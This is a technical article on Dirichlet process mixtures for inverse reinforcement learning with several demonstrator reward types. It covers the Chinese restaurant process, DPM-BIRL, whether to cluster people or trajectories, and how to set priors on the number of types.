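# Bayesian nonparametric mixtures for an unknown number of demonstrator reward types

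## Demonstrators with different rewards and the Dirichlet process mixture

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The answer is usually a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and most methods look for a single one. But the records often come from many people, who may have different aims even when they drive the same road or play the same game. A Dirichlet process mixture is a Bayesian model that sorts these people into groups, assigns one reward function to each group, and infers the number of groups from the data.

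*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) brought this mixture to IRL. One of its tests uses three simulated drivers on a three-lane road. The first likes to drive fast in the leftmost lane and avoids collisions. The second does the same in the rightmost lane. The third drives more slowly and likes to hit other cars. Their rewards depend only on six yes-or-no features, with one for collisions, three for the car's lane and two for its speed.

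Suppose an analyst receives the recordings without names and fits one set of preferences to all of them. The first two drivers disagree about lanes, so the fitted preference between left and right is close to zero. The third driver's crashes weaken the estimated dislike of collisions. The resulting reward function matches none of the drivers, and a car that acted on it would be more careless than two of the three would accept.

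Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, measured how pooling affects performance in a similar simulator. A person drove in four styles, from a safe one to a "nasty" one in which the driver hit every car and was willing to leave the road. The learner then had to act well on behalf of a driver with one of those styles. A learner that first grouped the earlier recordings by inferred goal did better than one that fitted all the recordings together and one that used only the current driver's data. The second result is consistent with Choi and Kim's objection to fitting each driver separately, the obvious way to avoid pooling, which is that one recording may hold too little data to determine a reward function.

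### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. It also has a reward $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ that gives later rewards less weight. For a driver, the state might consist of the car's lane, its speed and the positions of nearby cars.

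A policy $\pi$ says which action to take in each state. Its Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total of rewards from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy earns as much as possible from every state, and its Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The second term is why Q-values, rather than immediate rewards, explain behavior. For example, a driver who prefers the left lane may brake and briefly move into the right lane because that is the quickest way past a slow car.

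Most of the work on multiple rewards assumes that the reward is linear in known features,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} r_d\, \phi_d(s,a),$$

so that a reward function reduces to a vector of weights $r = (r_1,\dots,r_D)$. The first driver above has positive weights on the left lane and on high speed and a negative weight on collisions. In a small MDP the assumption costs nothing, because a separate feature for every state-action pair can reproduce any reward. In a large one, the analyst's choice of features limits what the method can discover.

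In IRL, the analyst knows the MDP except for its reward and looks for the reward that best explains a set of trajectories, each a recorded sequence of states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2018) list ambiguity among the central difficulties in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behavior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give a less degenerate example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which an agent keeps returning to the same few states and a high reward on any one of three of them would account for it. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations.

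### The Boltzmann likelihood and Bayesian IRL

People also make mistakes, so a usable model has to allow for actions that are not optimal. The Boltzmann likelihood does this by making an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. For trajectory $X_m$, with states $s_{m,h}$ and actions $a_{m,h}$ at steps $h = 1,\dots,H$,

$$P(X_m \mid r, \eta) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\exp\{\eta\, Q^*(s_{m,h}, a_{m,h}; r)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\eta\, Q^*(s_{m,h}, a'; r)\}}.$$

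The rationality parameter $\eta$ controls how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At $\eta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\eta$ grows the demonstrator comes close to always choosing the best one. Bajgar and colleagues still use this likelihood in 2026 and call it standard, though they write $\beta$ for $\eta$. Doubling every reward weight doubles every Q-value, so doubling $r$ and halving $\eta$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. Behavior alone therefore cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful choice. Choi and Kim treat $\eta$ as a constant common to all demonstrators.

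A simplified version of the lane example shows how this likelihood can distinguish drivers with different rewards. It has one state, two actions (keep left, keep right) and $\eta = 1$. Both actions lead back to the same state, so their Q-values differ only by their immediate rewards. If a left-lane driver's reward is 2 higher for left than for right, she keeps left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. A right-lane driver with the opposite preference keeps right equally often. If we pool equal numbers of their choices, the best single reward is the same for both lanes, so each choice has probability 0.5. The average log-likelihood per choice is then $-0.69$, compared with $-0.37$ when each driver has their own reward. Over 40 choices, the difference is about 13 log units, a likelihood ratio of several hundred thousand to one in favor of separate rewards.

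Ramachandran and Amir put a prior distribution on rewards and combined it with a Boltzmann likelihood through Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid X, \eta) \propto P(X \mid r, \eta)\, P(r).$$

Bayesian IRL outputs a distribution over reward functions, which suits a problem with many acceptable answers. The prior can carry knowledge of the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows only the range of the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior where most states should have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior for planning problems in which a few goal states carry high reward. They also proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss under the posterior.

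A distribution over rewards does not by itself account for demonstrators who disagree, because the likelihood above still multiplies all the data together under one $r$. The model has to include several rewards explicitly. In the two-lane example, as pooled data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around a difference of zero, a reward that neither driver has, instead of forming one peak for the left-lane driver and another for the right-lane driver.

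### A mixture with a fixed number of types

Call a reward function that a group of demonstrators shares exactly a reward type. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assumed $K$ of them, with type $j$ accounting for a share $\rho_j$ of the trajectories. Since nobody observes which type produced which trajectory, they fitted the model by expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating the memberships and re-estimating everything else. The E-step computes the probability that trajectory $i$ came from type $j$:

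$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j\, P(X_i \mid r_j, \eta)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \rho_l\, P(X_i \mid r_l, \eta)}.$$

The M-step sets each share $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ over trajectories. It then refits each $r_j$ by ordinary single-reward IRL on all the data, with trajectory $i$ counting in proportion to $z_{ij}$. (Their Q-function replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth average, which makes the likelihood differentiable.)

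They tried it on a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One demonstrator walked around the puddles and the other ignored them, and together they supplied 12 trajectories. The algorithm assigned the clear cases correctly and divided the ambiguous ones, such as a path that happened to miss the puddles, between clusters. However, the researchers had set $K = 5$ to allow for extra clusters, and EM returned five clusters with only two distinct policies among them. The researchers then picked out the two demonstrators by hand.

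That works when the experimenter already knows there are two. With real people the number is unknown, and a good fit does not reveal it. Grün and Malsiner-Walli (2022) explain in *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models* that an analyst can duplicate a component and divide its weight between the two copies without changing the mixture distribution. Setting $K$ too high therefore does not lower the likelihood the model can reach. Setting it too low groups unlike demonstrators together and brings back the pooling problem. One remedy is to fit a model for each plausible $K$ and compare their marginal likelihoods, the probability of the data after averaging over the unknown parameters. In IRL this takes a lot of computation, since every fit involves solving the MDP many times.

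*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) uses EM when the number of rewards is fixed in advance and a Dirichlet process mixture when it is unknown. EM is still in use, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) adapts it to continuous state spaces, with tutoring systems and healthcare as intended applications. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) grant that nonparametric Bayesian methods can infer the number of types but object to how much computation they need, especially in continuous spaces. Their own method, which also needs no preset $K$, clusters trajectories by similarity of behavior and then fits a reward to each cluster. This has a real drawback for anyone who wants to count goals, because the clusters may reflect strategy as well as goal, and two drivers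 who pursue the same goal in different ways can be placed in different clusters.

### The Dirichlet process in three forms

The Dirichlet process (DP) does away with $K$ by placing a prior on the whole distribution of rewards in the population. Call that distribution $G$. The prior, written $\mathrm{DP}(\alpha, G_0)$, has two settings. The base distribution $G_0$ is where each new type's reward function comes from, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ is the weight on opening new types. In the formal definition, as stated by Teh, in *Dirichlet Process*, one cuts the space of rewards into any finite set of regions $A_1,\dots,A_r$ and requires that

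$$(G(A_1),\dots,G(A_r)) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0(A_1),\dots,\alpha G_0(A_r)).$$

The Dirichlet distribution on the right is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. On average, $G$ puts the same share in each region as $G_0$ does. This definition is hard to picture, and in practice people use one of three equivalent constructions.

**A finite mixture with $K$ going to infinity.** Start with $K$ types whose population shares $p = (p_1,\dots,p_K)$ have a symmetric Dirichlet prior:

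$$p \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha/K,\dots,\alpha/K), \qquad c_i \mid p \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(p), \qquad r_k \sim G_0,$$

where $c_i$ is the type of demonstrator $i$. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, averages over the unknown shares and obtains the probability of each type given the demonstrators so far:

$$P(c_i = k \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}) = \frac{n_k + \alpha/K}{i - 1 + \alpha},$$

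with $n_k$ the number of earlier demonstrators of type $k$. Now let $K$ grow. For a type that already has members, $\alpha/K$ vanishes and the probability tends to $n_k/(i-1+\alpha)$. Any particular unused type becomes vanishingly unlikely, but there are more and more of them, and together they keep a probability of $\alpha/(i-1+\alpha)$. The division by $K$ is essential here. If the Dirichlet parameters stayed fixed while $K$ grew, nearly every demonstrator would land in a type of their own.

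**Stick-breaking.** This construction builds $G$ directly. Take a stick of length one, break off a random fraction, then break a random fraction off what remains, and so on without end:

$$v_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1,\alpha), \qquad \pi_k = v_k \prod_{l<k} (1 - v_l), \qquad r_k \sim G_0, \qquad G = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \pi_k\, \delta_{r_k}.$$

Here $\delta_{r_k}$ is a point mass at reward $r_k$, so $G$ is a list of reward functions with population shares $\pi_k$. With $\alpha = 1$, the shares average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The DP produces groups because $G$ consists entirely of point masses. Two demonstrators drawn from $G$ can therefore have exactly the same reward, whereas two independent draws from a smooth $G_0$ would never coincide.

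**The Chinese restaurant process.** The CRP leaves out the shares and describes only how the demonstrators are grouped. Each customer entering a restaurant with unlimited tables joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people there, or takes a new table with probability proportional to $\alpha$. These are the limiting probabilities from Neal's derivation. The table below shows the process for five drivers, with one trajectory each, for $\alpha = 1$.

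| Driver | Groups so far | Probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | new group: 1 | opens a group |
| B | {A} | join A: 1/2; new: 1/2 | joins A |
| C | {A, B} | join A and B: 2/3; new: 1/3 | opens a group |
| D | {A, B}, {C} | join A and B: 2/4; join C: 1/4; new: 1/4 | joins A and B |
| E | {A, B, D}, {C} | join A, B and D: 3/5; join C: 1/5; new: 1/5 | joins C |

Multiplying along the path gives the partition {A, B, D}, {C, E} a prior probability of $1 \times 1/2 \times 1/3 \times 2/4 \times 1/5 = 1/60$. The order of arrival is only a device. If C and E come first, followed by A, B and D, the factors are $1$, $1/2$, $1/3$, $1/4$ and $2/5$, and the product is again 1/60. In general, a partition of $M$ demonstrators into $K_+$ groups of sizes $n_1,\dots,n_{K_+}$ has probability

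$$P(\text{partition} \mid \alpha) = \frac{\alpha^{K_+} \prod_{k=1}^{K_+} (n_k - 1)!}{\prod_{i=1}^{M} (\alpha + i - 1)}.$$

There are 52 ways to partition five drivers into reward types. With $\alpha = 1$, the prior assigns probability 1/5 to all five sharing one type and 1/120 to each having a different type. Any two demonstrators share a type with prior probability $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is perhaps the easiest way to interpret $\alpha$.

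### The full model and what it counts

Choi and Kim joined this prior to Bayesian IRL and called the result DPM-BIRL. It assumes that the data arose as follows:

1. The CRP with concentration $\alpha$ assigns each trajectory $m$ to a cluster $c_m$.
2. Each cluster $k$ receives a reward vector $r_k$ from the base distribution, with every weight $r_{k,d}$ an independent normal draw with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.
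3. Each trajectory $X_m$ follows the Boltzmann likelihood under its cluster's reward, $P(X_m \mid r_{c_m}, \eta)$.

Bayes' rule then gives the joint posterior over the grouping and the rewards:

$$P(c, \{r_k\} \mid X, \eta, \mu, \sigma, \alpha) \;\propto\; P(c \mid \alpha) \prod_{k=1}^{K_+} \Big[ P(r_k \mid \mu, \sigma) \prod_{m:\, c_m = k} P(X_m \mid r_k, \eta) \Big].$$

The number of types depends on a tradeoff between the factors. An extra cluster lets its members have a reward that fits them better, but the CRP usually makes the finer grouping less probable, and the cluster's fit must be averaged over all the rewards the base distribution allows, most of which fit badly. In the five-driver example, the single group has a prior probability of 1/5 and the split {A, B, D}, {C, E} has 1/60, so the split becomes more probable only if the data are more than 12 times as likely under it. Drivers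 who disagree as sharply as those in the two-lane example would provide that much evidence within one trajectory, even after some loss to averaging. Drivers who differ only in a preference that seldom matters on the road might never provide it.

The averaging is also the main computational obstacle. Each candidate reward affects the likelihood through $Q^*$, which comes from solving an MDP, so the marginal likelihood of a cluster has no closed form. Statisticians call such a model non-conjugate, and fitting it requires sampling or approximation.

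The model makes the strong assumptions that all members of a cluster have identical rewards, that everyone has the same $\eta$, and that a reward never changes partway through a trajectory. The CRP assigns each trajectory to a cluster without any record of who produced it, so three trajectories from one person can fall into three clusters.

"Number of types" can also mean two things in a mixture. In *Is infinity that far?*, Argiento and De Iorio (2019) use *component* for a group that exists in the population and *cluster* for a component to which at least one observation belongs, and they complain that the literature often confuses the two. Grün and Malsiner-Walli compare components to the species living in a region and clusters to the species a naturalist has seen there. The gap between the two numbers can be large in small samples. For example, a reward type that makes up one eighth of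 the population will be absent from a random sample of five drivers about half the time, since $(7/8)^5 \approx 0.51$. Maximum likelihood fitting, including EM, normally takes the two numbers to be equal. A DP mixture assumes infinitely many components whatever the data, so the two numbers are never equal. The type count in a posterior sample is the number of clusters, which lies between one and the number of recorded trajectories.

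## Deciding whether to cluster people or trajectories

Choi and Kim gave every trajectory its own label because they assumed the analyst does not know who produced each one or how many people there were. Later work often keeps this setup. Mone and colleagues, for example, define the problem as one of unlabeled trajectories. But an analyst who knows who produced each trajectory can give each person a single label instead, which changes the evidence behind each label, the prior, and what the type count means.

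### The two likelihoods

Suppose $J$ people took part and person $j$ supplied $M_j$ trajectories, $X_{j1},\dots,X_{jM_j}$. With a label $c_{jt}$ for each trajectory, the likelihood is

$$P(X \mid c, r, \eta) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \prod_{t=1}^{M_j} P(X_{jt} \mid r_{c_{jt}}, \eta).$$

With a label $g_j$ for each person, it is

$$P(X \mid g, r, \eta) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \Big[ \prod_{t=1}^{M_j} P(X_{jt} \mid r_{g_j}, \eta) \Big].$$

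The second formula is the first with the restriction that all of a person's labels are the same. The CRP then applies to $J$ people instead of $M = \sum_j M_j$ trajectories. In the trajectory version, any two trajectories share a type with prior probability $1/(1+\alpha)$, whether they come from the same person or different people. With $\alpha = 1$, three trajectories from one person all share a type with a prior probability of only 1/3.

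Giving each person one label helps most when each recording is weak evidence. Suppose that in the two-lane example, left-lane drivers keep left 60% of the time and right-lane drivers 40%. The two types are equally common, the analyst already knows both rewards, and each recording holds five choices. A typical left-lane recording has three lefts and two rights, which favors the left-lane type by only 1.5 to 1. Labeling each recording with its more probable type is right 68% of the time. Extra recordings from other drivers cannot raise that figure, since the rewards are already known. But eight such recordings from one driver give odds of $1.5^8 \approx 26$ to 1, and labels based on eight recordings per driver are right about 90% of the time.

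In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations. Their model gives each trajectory a reward class and a level of randomness in its actions. When trajectories had ten actions each, more training trajectories improved the reward estimates but barely improved the classification of new trajectories. Longer trajectories improved both. Giving each person one label should work much like lengthening the trajectories, because each label is then inferred from more actions.

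### When a person changes goals

All of this depends on people keeping the same goal. In the earlier example with stronger preferences, drivers choose their favored lane 88% of the time. If we add one driver who wants the left lane in four recordings and the right lane in four others, she chooses the left lane about 20 times in 40 choices. Her log-likelihood is about $-45$ under either lane's reward and $-28$ under a reward with no lane preference. This gain of 17 log units will usually outweigh the penalty for adding a cluster, so the person-level model ends up with three types, including one that is indifferent between lanes, although there are only two goals and no driver is indifferent. With a label per trajectory, her log-likelihood is about $-15$ under the two real types.

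Some demonstrators switch between reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* reports a visit to a farm's onion-processing line, where workers alternated between two ways of sorting. They sometimes picked up a few onions to inspect them, and sometimes rolled the onions in place, which was faster but less accurate. The paper models the two techniques as two reward functions, so giving each worker a single label would have been wrong.

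Animals can also change strategy over time. Zhu and colleagues applied their model to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks and gave each bird a separate label each year. The mean age was 0.17 years in a class that flew southwest and 2.40 years in a class that mostly stayed north. This difference does not prove that individual birds switched, since it could also arise if northern birds lived longer. However, Zhu and colleagues cite research by Andrade and colleagues on Portuguese storks, in which the share migrating to Africa fell from 98% in the first year of life to 33% in the third. Differences in survival are very unlikely to explain so large a fall. Adults changed strategy in only 3 of 113 pairs of consecutive years. One label per bird would therefore suit adult storks fairly well but young ones badly.

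### The Mario Bros. experiment

Choi and Kim tested trajectory labels on three runs from each of four players of the game *Mario Bros.* All four tried to finish the level. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the speed runner avoided both. The reward had eight yes-or-no features, including killing an enemy, collecting a coin and reaching the end. Choi and Kim had a simulator of the game but no explicit transition probabilities, so they used an IRL method that does not need them.

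DPM-BIRL returned five clusters. For each, the table gives the two reward weights that Choi and Kim reported and the average results of a player acting on the learned reward in 20 randomly chosen levels.

| Cluster | Runs in the cluster | Weight on killing enemies | Weight on coins | Enemies killed | Coins collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 expert, 1 coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 21.60 |
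| 2 | 2 coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 21.55 |
| 3 | 2 enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 1 enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.90 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 3 speed runner | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 6.75 |

Choi and Kim counted one mistake, the coin collector's run that was put in the expert's cluster. They did not count the split of the enemy killer's runs between clusters 3 and 4, and a model that labels each trajectory does allow one player to have two rewards. But the two rewards are similar, since both favor killing and disfavor coins and lead to nearly the same number of coins, so reading the result as five kinds of player would count the enemy killer twice.

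Giving each player a single label would have prevented both outcomes, because the coin collector's three runs would have stayed together, as would the enemy killer's, and there could have been at most four clusters. It would also have reduced the number of possible groupings from more than four million for 12 runs to 15 for four players. Player labels could still have given the wrong answer by grouping all of the coin collector's runs with the expert's. They would also have hidden any real change in a player's style between runs.

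The trajectory-level result was still good for a method that did not use the demonstrators' names. Its adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the true grouping and is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match, works out to 0.63. EM reached 0.33 whether Choi and Kim allowed it four or eight clusters, even with 100 restarts.

### What the count refers to

If each trajectory is labeled separately, the number of types is the number of distinct goals in the recordings, and one person can contribute several. If each person gets one label, it is the number of kinds of people in the sample. The choice also changes the prior, since at $\alpha = 1$ the CRP's prior mean number of clusters is 3.1 for 12 runs and 2.1 for four players.

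The difference grows when some people supply far more data than others. Suppose one player records 100 runs, nine others record one run each, and none of the nine shares the first player's type. With trajectory labels and $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability that a new player's run belongs to that type is 100/110, or 91%. With player labels it is 1/11, or 9%. The first figure reflects the type's share of recorded runs, which is a poor guide to its share of players.

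Sample size also affects methods without a DP prior. Zhu and colleagues chose their number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and subtracts a penalty for each parameter that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. They set the sample size to 140, the number of bird-years. Four reward classes with three levels of randomness scored best, 5.73 points ahead of five classes with four levels, which has 13 more parameters. With the same fits but a sample size of 79, the number of birds, the larger model's extra penalty falls by $13 \times (\ln 140 - \ln 79) \approx 7.4$ points, and it scores better. Neither 140 nor 79 is clearly right for repeated observations of the same birds, so the BIC gives only weak evidence for four classes over five here.

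### Clustering people in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists used a DP to cluster people several years before Choi and Kim brought it to IRL. Navarro, Griffiths and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling individual differences using Dirichlet processes*, raised the same objections to pooling people and to fitting each one separately. In their example, 50 of 100 people name 13 as the unluckiest number, 40 name 4 and 10 name 87. The average is about 17, which nobody chose.

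In their model, each person belongs to one group, each group has its own probabilities for the possible responses, and the CRP applies to people. With data like these, each person needs a single label, because only the pattern across a person's responses can reveal more than one group. If each page view by a website visitor had its own label, for example, a mixture of several browsing profiles would fit no better than one profile with the average probabilities.

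Navarro and colleagues first simulated 100 people who each gave 100 responses, with 20 options per response and between 5 and 25 true groups. The model usually recovered about the right number, with a slight tendency to find too few. They then applied it to three real datasets:

- Ten people had learned to sort circles with a line through them into two categories, and their last 300 trials pointed to three or four groups. Two participants who had learned to use both features of the stimuli shared a group with 91% probability. Two others, who each relied on a different single feature, rarely joined them or each other.
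- The publication lists of 125 psychologists gave 12 to 17 groups, several of which matched fields such as social and developmental psychology.
- The page views of 1,000 visitors to a news site gave about 40 groups.

Some of the 40 groups are probably parts of a continuum rather than distinct types. Visitors who looked at only one kind of page, such as the weather, formed stable groups, but those who browsed more widely differed by degrees in how much they read of the front page, the news and the technology pages. Navarro and colleagues concluded that their model only partly captured this variation, because it requires everyone in a group to have exactly the same probabilities. Labeling people instead of recordings does not prevent a model from splitting a continuum into groups.

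### Giving each person a mix of types

Between the two kinds of label lies a model in which people share a set of types but use them in different proportions. Navarro and colleagues suggested a version of it for future work and called it an "idiosyncratic strategies model". For $K$ reward types, let $\pi_{jk}$ be the share of person $j$'s trajectories that pursue type $k$. The likelihood is

$$P(X \mid \pi, r, \eta) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \prod_{t=1}^{M_j} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{jk}\, P(X_{jt} \mid r_k, \eta), \qquad \pi_j \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\kappa\rho_1,\dots,\kappa\rho_K).$$

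Here $\rho_k$ is the average share of type $k$ across people, and $\kappa$ controls how closely each person's mix follows that average. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, each person uses a single type, as in the person-level model. As $\kappa$ grows, everyone has the same mix and names stop mattering, as in the trajectory-level model. Two trajectories by one person share a type with prior probability

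$$\frac{1 + \kappa \sum_k \rho_k^2}{1 + \kappa}.$$

For two equally common types, the probability that two trajectories from the same person share a type is 0.95 at $\kappa = 0.1$, 0.75 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.55 at $\kappa = 10$, compared with 0.5 for trajectories from different people. An analyst can also estimate $\kappa$ from the data to learn how consistent people are. A hierarchical DP removes the need to fix $K$.

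The model suits the onion sorters, but it needs many recordings per person. If two types are equally common, $\kappa = 1$, and a player's three runs all clearly belong to one type, the posterior mean for the other type's share is still 1/8. The model also doesn't cover a goal that changes partway through a recording. That requires splitting the trajectory, as Michini and How (2012) did with subgoals and as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* does with rewards that can switch at any state.

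### A rule for choosing

Where names are available, a trajectory-level fit gives a rough indication of how consistent people are. In the *Mario Bros.* result, 8 of the 12 pairs of runs by the same player share a cluster, compared with 3 of the 54 pairs by different players. The names clearly carry information that the trajectory-level prior ignores. But a same-person rate below one does not show that people change goals. In the example with five weak choices per recording, only 57% of same-driver pairs would receive matching labels, even though every driver has a single goal. Knowledge of the setting therefore has to carry much of the decision:

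1. If nobody recorded who produced each trajectory, label trajectories and report the count as a number of goals in the recordings.
2. If the names are known and each person's goal should be stable over the study, label people. The case for this is strongest when recordings are short.
3. If goals may change at known times, such as between a young stork's migrations, give each person one label per period.
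4. If goals may change at unknown times, give each person a mix of types when there are many recordings per person. When there are few, label trajectories and do not report the count as a number of kinds of people.

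## Setting the prior on how many types there are

A Dirichlet process mixture does not fix the number of types, but $\alpha$ and the number of demonstrators together imply a prior on it. When the data are weak, this prior can largely determine the estimated number of types. Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, simulated noisy measurements from 100 sites that belonged to 5, 10 or 30 components. Under a common default prior on $\alpha$, the noisiest data gave a posterior mean of about 1.5 clusters in all three cases. When Lee set the prior mean to 30 clusters, the data from 30 components gave a posterior mean of about 25, with wide uncertainty.

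### The expected type count

Take $n$ demonstrators with one label each. Once $i$ demonstrators have joined groups, the CRP has the next one open a new group with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i)$, whatever groups the first $i$ formed. The expected type count is the sum of these probabilities:

$$E[K_+ \mid \alpha] = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 100$, the expected number of types is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/100 \approx 5.2$. For $\alpha = 5$ and $n = 20$, it is about 8.5. The later terms are close to $\alpha/i$, so the sum grows like $\alpha \log n$. At $\alpha = 1$, going from 100 to 1,000 demonstrators adds only 2.3 types. But $\alpha \log n$ is an unreliable approximation in small samples. For $\alpha = 5$ and $n = 20$, it gives 15 types, while $\alpha\log(1+n/\alpha)$ gives 8.0.

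The openings are independent events, so their variances also add, giving the count a variance of $\sum_i \alpha i/(\alpha+i)^2$. For $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 100$, the standard deviation is 1.9 types. Fixing $\alpha$ is therefore a fairly strong assumption about the number of types, although people often choose this model to avoid making one.

### Large groups attract new members

Suppose 50 demonstrators have formed groups of 30, 15 and 5, and $\alpha = 1$. The next demonstrator joins the largest group with probability 30/51 (59%), the middle one with 15/51 (29%) and the smallest with 5/51 (10%), and opens a new group with 1/51 (2%). Statisticians call this tendency of larger groups to attract more new members the rich-get-richer property.

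Changing $\alpha$ changes how many groups the CRP prior favors but not how even they are, given their number. This is because the group sizes $n_k$ enter the formula for the probability of a partition only through the product of $(n_k-1)!$ over the groups, which does not involve $\alpha$. The factorials strongly favor uneven groups. For the 12 *Mario Bros.* runs in their four true groups of three, the product is $(2!)^4 = 16$. For any particular partition into one group of nine and three groups of one, it is $8! = 40{,}320$, which is 2,520 times as large.

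There are many more ways to form even groups than uneven ones, which only partly offsets this preference. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, show that, given the number of groups, the probability of a list of sizes is proportional to $1/(n_1 n_2 \cdots n_{K_+})$. For 50 demonstrators in two groups, this gives a 23% chance that one person is alone, a 53% chance that the smaller group has at most five members, and a 0.9% chance of an even split.

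That may be a reasonable belief about volunteers who mostly want the same thing, but it is a poor one for a study that recruited similar numbers of taxi drivers, truck drivers and commuters because the researchers expected their goals to differ. The tendency toward very small groups also affects how the count behaves in large samples. *Inconsistency of Pitman–Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2014) proves this, and a later section explains it.

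### Putting a prior on α

An analyst who is unsure of $\alpha$ can give it a prior, usually a Gamma distribution. In Lee's method, the analyst states how many clusters to expect among the $n$ units and how uncertain that number is, and software finds the Gamma prior that gives the cluster count the matching mean and variance. For 50 units, a mean of 5 and a variance of 10, the Gamma prior has shape 1.41 and rate 1.08. The cluster count then has a median of 4 and a 90% interval from 1 to 11.

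Lee also checks what such a prior implies about population shares. With $\alpha$ fixed, a randomly chosen unit belongs to a component that holds more than a fraction $t$ of the population with probability $(1-t)^\alpha$. Averaged over the Gamma distribution above, this probability is 0.50 for $t = 0.5$. Someone who meant "about five types of roughly equal size" would probably reject a prior with even odds that a given person belongs to a majority type. Lee's procedure can lower the probability to 0.40, but the expected number of types then rises to 5.9, so a single parameter cannot give both few types and no dominant type.

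Some beliefs about the count alone also cannot be expressed as a prior on $\alpha$. With 100 units and a mean of 6.5 clusters, the variance of the count cannot fall below 4.5 under any such prior. A Gamma prior can match an analyst's 80% confidence that the count lies between 3 and 10, but not 95% confidence in the same range.

Vicentini and Jermyn (2025), in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, object to tying the prior to the sample size, since $\alpha$ describes a population that does not change when more people enroll. They base the prior on population shares. Lee defends basing it on the number of types in the sample when a study has a fixed set of units, which seems right for a finished set of recordings. Population shares are the better basis for a system that keeps collecting demonstrations. A simple way to use them is to ask how likely two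 random demonstrators are to have the same reward type and set $1/(1+\alpha)$ to that probability.

### Pitman–Yor processes and mixtures of finite mixtures

The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter to the CRP, a discount $d$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the discount factor of an MDP). The other parameter, the strength $\theta$, plays the part of $\alpha$. With $i$ demonstrators in $K_+$ groups, the next one joins group $k$ or opens a new group with probabilities

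$$\frac{n_k - d}{i + \theta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\theta + d K_+}{i + \theta}.$$

The rule moves a little probability from each existing group to future groups, so new types keep appearing. At $d = 0$ it reduces to the CRP. With $d = 0.5$, $\theta = 1$ and $n = 100$, the expected count is about 20.7, four times the CRP's 5.2. The count grows like $n^d$ instead of $\log n$, and many of the extra groups are tiny. Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010), in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*, recommend the process for language, where rare words are plentiful. It would suit demonstrators only if we had good reason to expect many rare goals.

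A mixture of finite mixtures (MFM) assumes that the population has a finite number of types and puts a prior on that number:

$$K \sim p(K), \qquad (p_1,\dots,p_K) \mid K \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\lambda,\dots,\lambda), \qquad r_k \sim G_0.$$

The Dirichlet parameters stay at $\lambda$ instead of shrinking with $K$ as they do in the DP, and $p(K)$ keeps the number of types in check. Miller and Harrison's 2015 paper shows that this model has a seating rule much like the CRP's. A demonstrator joins group $k$ with probability proportional to $n_k + \lambda$ and opens a new group with probability proportional to $\lambda V_n(K_+ + 1)/V_n(K_+)$, where $n$ includes the newcomer and

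$$V_n(t) = \sum_{k \ge t} p(k)\, \frac{k(k-1)\cdots(k-t+1)}{\lambda k(\lambda k+1)\cdots(\lambda k+n-1)}.$$

The analyst can compute these numbers before fitting, and most samplers written for the DP then need only small changes.

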